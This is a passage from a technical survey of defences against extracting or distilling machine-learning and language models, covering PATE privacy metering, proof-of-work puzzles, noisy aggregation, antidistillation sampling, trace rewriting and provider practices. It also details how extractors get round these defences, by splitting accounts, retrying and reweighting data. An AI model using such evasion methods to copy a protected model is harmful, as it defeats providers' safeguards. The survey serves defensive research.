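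Before users can read their answers, their computers have to solve a puzzle. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer tries different endings until the string's hash starts with enough zeros. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random. Finding k leading zeros in binary takes about 2^k attempts on average, but the server can check the solution with one calculation. The original puzzle counted hexadecimal zeros, each of which makes it 16 times as hard, so the researchers switched to binary for finer control.

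To set the difficulty, the server adds up the privacy loss from all the user's queries and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The required computing time grows exponentially with the difference. The researchers set the growth rate so that an ordinary user's total time would at most double.

### What the puzzles cost each kind of user

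The experiments used eight extraction attacks and four datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10). The ensembles had 250 teachers for MNIST and SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-10. An ordinary user sent random images of the kind the model was trained on. The table gives the total time for all the queries, with and without puzzles, and the task accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Dataset and source of queries | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
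|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary user | 10,000 | 74 | 84 | 98.4% |
| MNIST, extractor with realistic images | 8,000 | 59 | 67 | 99.5% |
| MNIST, extractor with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| MNIST, extractor with artificial images | 2 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, extractor with realistic images | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
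| CIFAR-10, extractor with unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |

The puzzles slowed attackers who queried with unrelated photographs by a factor of more than 170, a delay of about six hours for MNIST and 24 hours for CIFAR-10. That might discourage a casual attacker, but it is a short wait for someone who would otherwise have to build a labelled dataset. An attacker with several computers could also solve many puzzles at once.

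The puzzles hardly affected attackers who had realistic images. These attackers used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, to learn from the images the API had labelled and an equal number of unlabelled ones. On MNIST, 100 labels were enough for 98.0% accuracy, and getting them took about one second, including the time spent solving puzzles.

On CIFAR-10, this extractor's total privacy cost was even lower than the ordinary user's (22,378 against 25,147 on the paper's scale), but only because it sent 8,000 queries instead of 9,000. Both averaged about 2.8 per query because both sent random images from the same source. Privacy cost therefore cannot be used to distinguish a customer from an extractor whose queries look like a customer's.

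The system therefore measures how unusual a user's queries are. With teachers trained on house numbers, a photograph of a truck has a high privacy cost whether or not its label helps train the copy. In one attack on MNIST, the extractor queried with slightly altered real digits. These queries had a lower total privacy cost than the ordinary user's, but the copy was only 81.4% accurate. With MixMatch, the copy reached 99.5% accuracy at a similar privacy cost per query.

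Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to lower their costs. Attackers who chose the images their own copy was most confident about reduced the cost but usually ended up with a less accurate copy. Knowing the exact costs gave no real advantage with realistic images, because these all cost about the same.

Knowing how much privacy budget each query would use helped an extractor that queried an SVHN model with unrelated photographs. By choosing the photographs that used the least budget, it finished 25,000 queries in 254 seconds, about as fast as an ordinary user, and its copy was 88.3% accurate. Without this knowledge, the same number of queries took about 69 hours and produced a copy that was 92.5% accurate. An attacker would not normally know how much budget a query uses, because calculating it requires the private training data.

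An attacker might find it easier to use several accounts, because the required time grows exponentially with each account's excess privacy loss. Dividing that excess among ten accounts would greatly reduce the total work. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker must still solve puzzles for every account. They suggest setting each puzzle's difficulty by the privacy loss from that query alone, but leave this to future work. This change would remove the benefit of splitting queries across accounts, but realistic queries would still require little computation.

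### Metering a single model

Most providers have a single model rather than an ensemble, so Dziedzic and colleagues adapted a nearest-neighbour version of PATE for them. The provider passes each training record through its model and stores the last layer's output, a list of numbers representing the record. For each new query, the provider finds the k training records whose outputs are most similar to the query's. These records replace the teachers, and each record's true label counts as one vote. The provider then calculates a privacy cost from the vote counts as before.

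In this version, 10,000 unrelated photographs used about eleven times as much privacy budget as the same number of ordinary MNIST digits, compared with about twice as much when the teachers voted. But 8,000 realistic queries from the MixMatch extractor still used slightly less than the ordinary user's 10,000.

Metering also takes the provider extra computing time. With the PATE ensemble, answering 64 SVHN queries and calculating their privacy loss took 2.17 seconds, against 0.25 seconds for the answers alone. For MNIST, metering roughly doubled the time.

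### Other ways to meter extraction

Some researchers have tried to measure more directly how much of a model each user has seen. An early example, *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), proposes a monitor, mainly for decision trees, that shows a model's owner how much of the model each user could recover from the answers so far. The monitor can also combine the queries of a group of users, which addresses collusion if the provider knows which accounts belong together.

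*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to measure how much of an encoder's output range each user has seen. An encoder is a model that turns an image into a long list of numbers for use in other tasks. The method divides the space of possible outputs into 4,096 buckets and counts how many each user's answers have filled. A customer with one task usually gets similar outputs and fills few buckets, while someone copying the whole encoder needs varied outputs, which fill many.

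The service adds noise that grows exponentially with this coverage. At the main settings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0002 when a user has filled 30% of the buckets and 1 when they have filled 80%. A standard deviation of 0.5 is enough to reduce accuracy on the test tasks to chance.

Customers who used the protected encoder to classify CIFAR-10 images reached 90.2% accuracy, against 90.4% without the defence. On the same task, the defence lowered the accuracy of an encoder stolen with 50,000 queries from 65.2% to 35.7%. With 100,000 queries, it lowered the stolen encoder's accuracy from 68.1% to 12.0%, because the extra queries filled more buckets and so increased the noise.

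To discourage using several accounts, B4B also transforms each account's outputs differently, for instance by shuffling the numbers. An extractor then has to send some of the same images through two accounts to learn how their outputs correspond. The copy reached 39.6% with two accounts sending 50,000 queries each, and 26.6% with six accounts sharing 100,000 queries. With ten accounts, matching the accounts used up every query and left no usable data. These tests kept the total near 100,000 queries, so an attacker who sends more might do better.

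PATE could not easily use this protection, because a label such as "fox" has to mean the same thing to every customer. The meter also depends on the extractor wanting the whole encoder. An extractor that wants to copy a classifier for one task may need queries no more varied than an ordinary customer's.

In *Caliber*, Wang and colleagues add noise only to the answers given to accounts that a separate detector has flagged. The provider chooses how accurate a flagged account's answers should be, and the method calculates how much noise to add to the model's scores. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, the actual accuracy differed from the chosen accuracy by an average of between 0.6% and 1.4%. A customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers but keeps access, so the provider can flag more accounts.

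They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed to reduce the noise in one answer. An extractor that can tolerate only a tenth of the noise variance must send the same input at least ten times. This bound does not cover an extractor that trains on many different inputs and lets the errors average out. Wang and colleagues note that finding a lower bound on the number of queries needed for extraction itself remains an open problem, so a provider has no theorem for choosing a safe query limit.

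## Noisy aggregation for language models

A classifier answers each query with one label, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a served ensemble would need a noisy vote for every token. With the noise that PATE used for MNIST, the worst-case formula gives an ε of about 3.1 for the 300 votes in a 300-token reply, slightly more than it gives for the 286 labels that trained the whole MNIST student. A total ε of 8 would cover fewer than six such replies.

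### Why text is hard to vote on

Each vote also has far more possible outcomes, and the noise can make any of them win. With only ten digits to choose from, noise almost never overturns a unanimous vote. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) used Gemma, a Google language model with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. If noise with σ = 40 is added to every token's vote count, the largest addition is usually around 180 votes, so even a unanimous vote of 250 teachers would lose about 5% of the time to a token that no teacher chose. A 100-token reply would contain about five such tokens.

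A provider can avoid most stray tokens by shortening the list. If a public model that has never seen the private data picks the 100 most likely tokens, and the teachers may vote only for those, the chance of a stray token after a unanimous vote falls to about 0.05%. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use a shortlist of 200 in their system. However, a shortlist may omit words that are common in the private text but rare elsewhere, such as drug names. Amin and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which allowed only 100 common tokens, could not closely imitate such text.

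Shortlists do not help when several answers are equally good. A sentence that begins "The patient reported" can continue in many ways, unlike a photograph of a fox, which has one right label. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how this splits the vote. If ten continuations are equally good and each of 250 teachers picks one at random, each continuation gets about 25 votes, too few to stand out from noise with σ = 40. Less noise would not fully solve the problem, because noisy max favours the leader too strongly. A continuation that should appear half as often as the favourite would hardly appear at all, and the text would lose much of its variety.

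The teachers are also expensive to run. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), which introduces the PMixED method, notes that an ensemble of language models uses a lot of memory and slows every prediction. Cohen and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which all the teachers share one model and differ only in their prompts, each containing a different part of the private data. This needs no training, but the provider still has to run the model once per teacher. At the price they quote, about $1 per million tokens, a 300-token reply would cost at least 33 cents with 250 prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

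### Helping the teachers agree

Hot PATE reduces vote splitting by giving every teacher the same random numbers. For each token j, the provider draws a number u_j from an exponential distribution. Each teacher then votes for

the token j with the largest p_j / u_j

where p_j is the probability that this teacher assigns to token j. A small u_j makes a token more attractive to every teacher at once. Viewed alone, each teacher still picks each token with exactly its own probability p_j. But two teachers with identical probabilities now always pick the same token. In the example with ten good continuations, all 250 votes go to one of them, and a fresh set of random numbers would probably send them all to another.

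Teachers with different probabilities agree less often. If d is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one teacher's distribution into the other's, the two pick the same token with probability

(1 − d) / (1 + d)

With d = 0.2, two teachers agree 67% of the time. If they chose independently among ten equally likely tokens, they would agree 10% of the time.

Each vote depends only on the teacher's own data and the shared numbers, so changing one record still changes at most one vote. The provider can therefore keep PATE's noise and privacy accounting. Cohen and colleagues report that their method reduced the privacy loss for a given output quality by orders of magnitude in tests that included generating synthetic records.

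Preserving variety is meant to let a student learn the teachers' whole range of answers by sampling repeatedly. An extractor could learn that range in the same way.

### Private synthetic text, step by step

Amin and colleagues wanted to produce text that resembles a private dataset without exposing any record in it. Their method combines many predictions, as PATE does, but draws each token at random instead of taking a noisy maximum.

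1. The provider divides the private records into separate batches, for example of 250 each, and writes one prompt per record that asks the model for similar text.
2. It runs the model on every prompt in a batch. Each prompt yields a score for every token that could come next.
3. For each prompt, it shifts the scores so that the highest equals a limit c, and raises any score below −c to −c.
4. It averages the scores across the batch and draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(average score / τ). The temperature τ sets how random the choice is.
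5. It adds the chosen token to every prompt in the batch and repeats the process until the text ends.

The limit c keeps any one record from having much influence. With c = 10, τ = 2 and 250 records per batch, adding or removing one record shifts each average score by at most 0.04 and changes the probability of any token by at most about 4%. Language models normally draw tokens at random, and this randomness also serves as the privacy noise.

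Adding separate noise would do much more damage. Amin and colleagues calculate that, when the model is certain of the next token, Gaussian noise with a comparable guarantee would produce a wrong token about 15% of the time. The chance of generating 30 tokens without an error would be less than 1%.

Each token still has a privacy cost. For r tokens from a batch of s records,

ρ = (r/2) · (c / sτ)²

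ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ))

With c = 10, τ = 2, s = 255 and δ = 10⁻⁶, an ε of 1 allows about 90 tokens per batch. Each record belongs to only one batch, so the privacy losses of different batches do not add up. More private data therefore allows more synthetic text at the same ε.

To conserve the privacy budget, the provider also runs the model on a prompt that contains no private records. A noisy test compares this public prediction with the batch's average prediction. If they are close, the provider draws the token from the public prediction, which uses none of the budget. The test itself uses a little of the budget, but only when the provider goes on to use a private token.

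In an experiment on about 27,000 database records of American films, with batches of 255 and ε = 1, the public prompt increased the number of synthetic records from 94 to 893 and the share that passed a format check from 74% to 93%. The prompt helped because it let the model predict brackets and field names without any private data.

On ordinary prose, the output ranged from 2,500 film reviews at ε = 1 to 200,000 business reviews at ε = 10. Earlier private-prediction methods had produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels. However, the guarantee at ε = 10 is weak, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

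The synthetic text can also serve as examples in another model's prompt, which is called private in-context learning. An older OpenAI model sorted news stories into four topics with 24.8% accuracy when given no examples, 84.7% with 64 real examples, and 78.7% with 64 synthetic examples generated at ε = 1. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) extends the method by grouping similar records into batches and replacing the average with a median.

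### What an extractor would receive

None of these methods was designed to prevent extraction, and nobody appears to have published a test of one as a defence against it. Amin and colleagues trained classifiers on their synthetic text. The results fell short of the best private fine-tuning but matched or beat one version of it, so privately generated text can be good training material.

Their free public tokens show that the guarantee has little to do with the model. "Public" means only that the prompt contains no private record, and the model that completes it could still be a company's most valuable secret. An extractor interested in the model's general abilities would learn them from these tokens, and the provider could supply any number of them without using the privacy budget.

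The same applies whenever the teachers share a base model. Their answers may differ on what is in their private records, but they have the same grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. Where that shared knowledge determines the answer, the vote is nearly unanimous and the noise rarely changes the outcome.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's experiment shows how much text can be generated without added noise. They trained 128 adapters, which are small add-ons to a shared GPT-2 model, each on about half of a collection of mostly Wikipedia articles. One adapter, chosen at random and kept secret, supplies the answers. The system uses PAC privacy, which sets the noise according to how much the adapters disagree, so a token they all agree on needs none.

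As the researchers tightened the privacy setting, the noise grew by four orders of magnitude, and the share of tokens it changed, among those on which the adapters disagreed, rose from 26% to 52%. Accuracy stayed flat because the adapters agreed on most tokens and many of the extra changes did no harm. At the strictest setting, the system kept at least 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while an attacker who had seen a million tokens could correctly guess whether a record was in the training data at most 51.08% of the time. The noise would not affect most of those million tokens if an extractor trained on them.

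PMixED would do more to limit a copy. It moves each privately trained model's predictions towards those of a public model until the difference is within a set bound, then averages them and samples a token from the result. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), which builds on PMixED, explains that PMixED divides its privacy budget equally among the predictions it plans to make. A provider that plans for more predictions therefore has to keep each one closer to the public model's.

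In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's comparison, PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement available without privacy protection, and only 1% to 3% when the privacy budget had to cover a million tokens. In the million-token case, neither a copy trained on the answers nor the customers would gain much beyond what the public model already offered. This limit would apply from the first token, because the provider has to decide in advance how many tokens the budget will cover.

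### Paraphrases, wrong answers and missing reasoning

The closest evidence on whether altered text hinders copying comes from defences with no privacy guarantee. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences on one pair of models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The deployed model had 14 billion parameters and the copy had 7 billion. The extractor sent 10,000 prompts (3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 on general tasks) and trained the copy on the answers as received.

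The table compares the copy's scores with those of the defended service. The mathematics scores are from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the code scores are from HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks. The defended service's scores are calculated from the percentage losses that Jiang reports.

| Defence | Copy, mathematics | Copy, code | Service, mathematics | Service, code |
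|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Full paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% | 97.6% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% | 91.5% |

Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the copy, but it introduced errors into the code that customers received. The wrong answers are the nearest equivalent to PATE's noise, since the service chose at random which prompts to answer incorrectly. They lowered the service's mathematics score by 18 points and the copy's by about one, which left the copy more accurate than the service. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding noise to the scores of text classifiers produced the same pattern.

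The code result is weaker evidence because the supposedly wrong programs usually still passed the tests. Jiang created the wrong answers by asking the deployed model to make a mistake. In conversation, wrong answers lowered the copy's score from 8.20 to 7.63, as graded by a language model on a scale of 1 to 10.

Removing the reasoning was the only change that seriously damaged the copy, and it did so only in mathematics. It would have harmed customers with mathematics problems more than the extractor, because the deployed model's accuracy fell to 12.6% without its written steps. Code was hardly affected, perhaps because a program already contains the steps of its own solution.

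Small differences in these scores mean little, since the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% on code is four tasks. The copy also started out as a capable model, so its score may have stayed stable partly because it had little to learn from the answers. Jiang notes that copying may have been easier because the two models are related. But the extractor did not try to filter out wrong answers, although doing so would have been easy for many of the mathematics and programming prompts.

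### How often an extractor may retry

Antidistillation sampling, a defence from 2025, alters the output more deliberately. As the deployed model generates text, the provider uses a small stand-in for the copy to estimate which tokens would make the text less useful for training, and makes those tokens more likely. A setting λ controls the strength of the defence. In the original tests, it lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the deployed model's by 20%.

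Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, repeated these tests in June 2026 with a more persistent extractor. They kept the original models and the same 5,231 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but separated two limits that earlier work had treated as one: the number of different prompts the extractor has (the data budget) and the number of times it may call the service (the query budget). In the original tests the two were equal, so the extractor asked each question once.

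Even with equal budgets, the defence was weaker than reported. It often produced repetitive passages, and deleting them before training restored much of the copy's accuracy. The researchers then let the extractor ask again, up to twice, when an answer was wrong. At the three mildest of five settings, a query budget of twice the number of prompts nearly restored the accuracy the copy would have had without the defence.

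This raises the question of how many retries a fair test should allow. Libon and colleagues base their answer on the harm to customers. A customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again, so a stronger defence makes customers send more queries. The researchers see no reason to assume that an extractor would send fewer. They therefore define

matched-utility budget = number of prompts × average number of queries a user needs to get a correct answer

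If customers needed 1.4 queries per prompt on average, the extractor could send about 7,300 queries for its 5,231 prompts. With this budget, the copy recovered nearly all of its accuracy even at the stronger settings. The researchers interpolated these accuracies from their other results instead of measuring them. They also left out the problems that the service failed to solve in 16 attempts, so their estimate of the budget is too low.

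The argument depends on whether customers and the extractor can recognise a wrong answer. That is easy for school mathematics with known solutions, but much harder for legal advice or an essay. Where neither can recognise one, customers would not know when to retry, and the extractor could not select the correct answers.

Suppose a two-class PATE ensemble returns the wrong label 40% of the time. A customer who wants to be 95% sure of the majority's choice has to send the same input about 65 times and take the most common answer. By Angluin and Laird's formula, an extractor needs only about 25 times as many labels as it would without noise. An extractor allowed as many queries per input as this customer can therefore more than make up for the noise. Caching the answer to each input would stop both the extractor and the customer from retrying.

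### Defences aimed at the copy's training

An extractor can also make better use of the answers it already has. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model the contest as a game in which the provider changes its answers within a limit on lost quality, and the extractor then decides how much weight to give each one in training. If v(x, y) measures how much answer y to prompt x would improve the copy, the extractor's best choice is

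weight of (x, y) ∝ exp(η · v(x, y))

where a higher η concentrates training on the most useful answers. The provider's best response has the same form with a minus sign, so that the most useful answers become less likely.

Calculating v is slow, so the researchers propose a cheaper defence called Product-of-Experts. It compares the deployed model with a small stand-in for the copy and draws tokens with probability proportional to

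(deployed model's probability)^(1 − γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

This makes tokens less likely when the deployed model gives them a much higher probability than the stand-in does, since those tokens probably reflect abilities the copy still lacks. Like PMixED, the defence makes a strong model's text more like a weaker model's, but it provides no privacy guarantee.

The table gives the results on GSM8K. Both copies used the same answers, and the extractor sent no extra queries.

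| Defence | Service's accuracy | Copy, all answers weighted equally | Copy, useful answers weighted more | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the copy's score by 23 points, but the drop was only about five points when the extractor weighted its data, roughly the same as the service's loss. Product-of-Experts did slightly better in that comparison and ran faster. A language model used as a grader also rated its written reasoning as easier to check. Allouah and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence by its running time, the quality of its text and its effect on an extractor that adapts. They consider their results a lower bound on what an extractor could recover, and conclude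 that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) make a more optimistic case in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They instruct a second language model to rewrite the deployed model's reasoning before the customer sees it, keeping the final answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning less useful for training. Another model improved these instructions over many rounds by testing how much they harmed stand-in copies.

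The best instructions reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark, and more capable copies lost more accuracy. The service's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on the harder benchmark, because the second model corrected mistakes as it rewrote. Ma and colleagues also tried two countermeasures, paraphrasing the rewritten text and giving more weight to its key steps, but both made the copy worse.

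These results are much stronger than those for antidistillation sampling, but part of the benefit to customers came from the choice of models. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the deployed model only 7 billion. A company protecting its best model would have no stronger one to correct its mistakes. Allouah and colleagues also report that trace rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of the reasoning, which matters to a customer who wants to check an answer. The tests covered only copies trained directly on the rewritten text, and the researchers acknowledge that the instructions might not work as well against unfamiliar copies.

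Further training of the copy may undo some defences. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that antidistillation sampling at low and moderate strengths lost almost all its effect once the copy was also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Jiang's paraphrasing and Ma and colleagues' rewriting both reword the answer, but only Ma and colleagues' method selects changes for the harm they do to training. The difference resembles that between random and deliberately chosen label errors. PATE's random noise is more like the alterations that hardly affected Jiang's copy.

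### What providers do in practice

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes the campaigns mentioned earlier, which involved 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, to the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It adds that distillation is also a legitimate and widely used method, which leading laboratories apply to their own models.

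Most of Anthropic's response to model extraction focuses on identifying who is querying its models. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*, the company has introduced behavioural fingerprinting, stronger account verification and classifiers to detect extraction, and it shares technical indicators with other companies and the authorities. It has also taken measures to make its models' outputs less useful for unauthorised training.

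Libon and colleagues describe two measures of this kind that became public when source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. One adds invented tool definitions to the model's instructions. The other replaces the reasoning between the model's actions with a summary. OpenAI likewise shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning.

Summaries are the closest counterpart in text to hard labels returned without scores. The customer still gets the full answer but less of the information behind it. Like hard labels, summaries can still help train a copy. In tests with summaries from commercial models, Allouah and colleagues found that even a copy that weighted all its training data equally gained some ability.

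In September 2026, a US government advisory recommended subtly altering the responses to suspicious queries. This would spare most customers the errors that PATE introduces for everyone, but it depends on identifying the right accounts. A customer flagged by mistake might not notice the altered answers as they would a refusal.

None of these measures involves a noisy vote among separately trained models, and no major provider appears to have reported using one against extraction. Jiang dismisses differential privacy for this purpose because the noise needed for text would be impractically large. Amin and colleagues' results show that this claim is too broad for a fixed batch of synthetic text, but a public service would need far more votes. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 300 tokens, an ensemble voting on each token would have had to hold 4.8 billion votes. At PATE's MNIST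 noise setting, the worst-case formula allows about 1,700 votes for an ε of 8.
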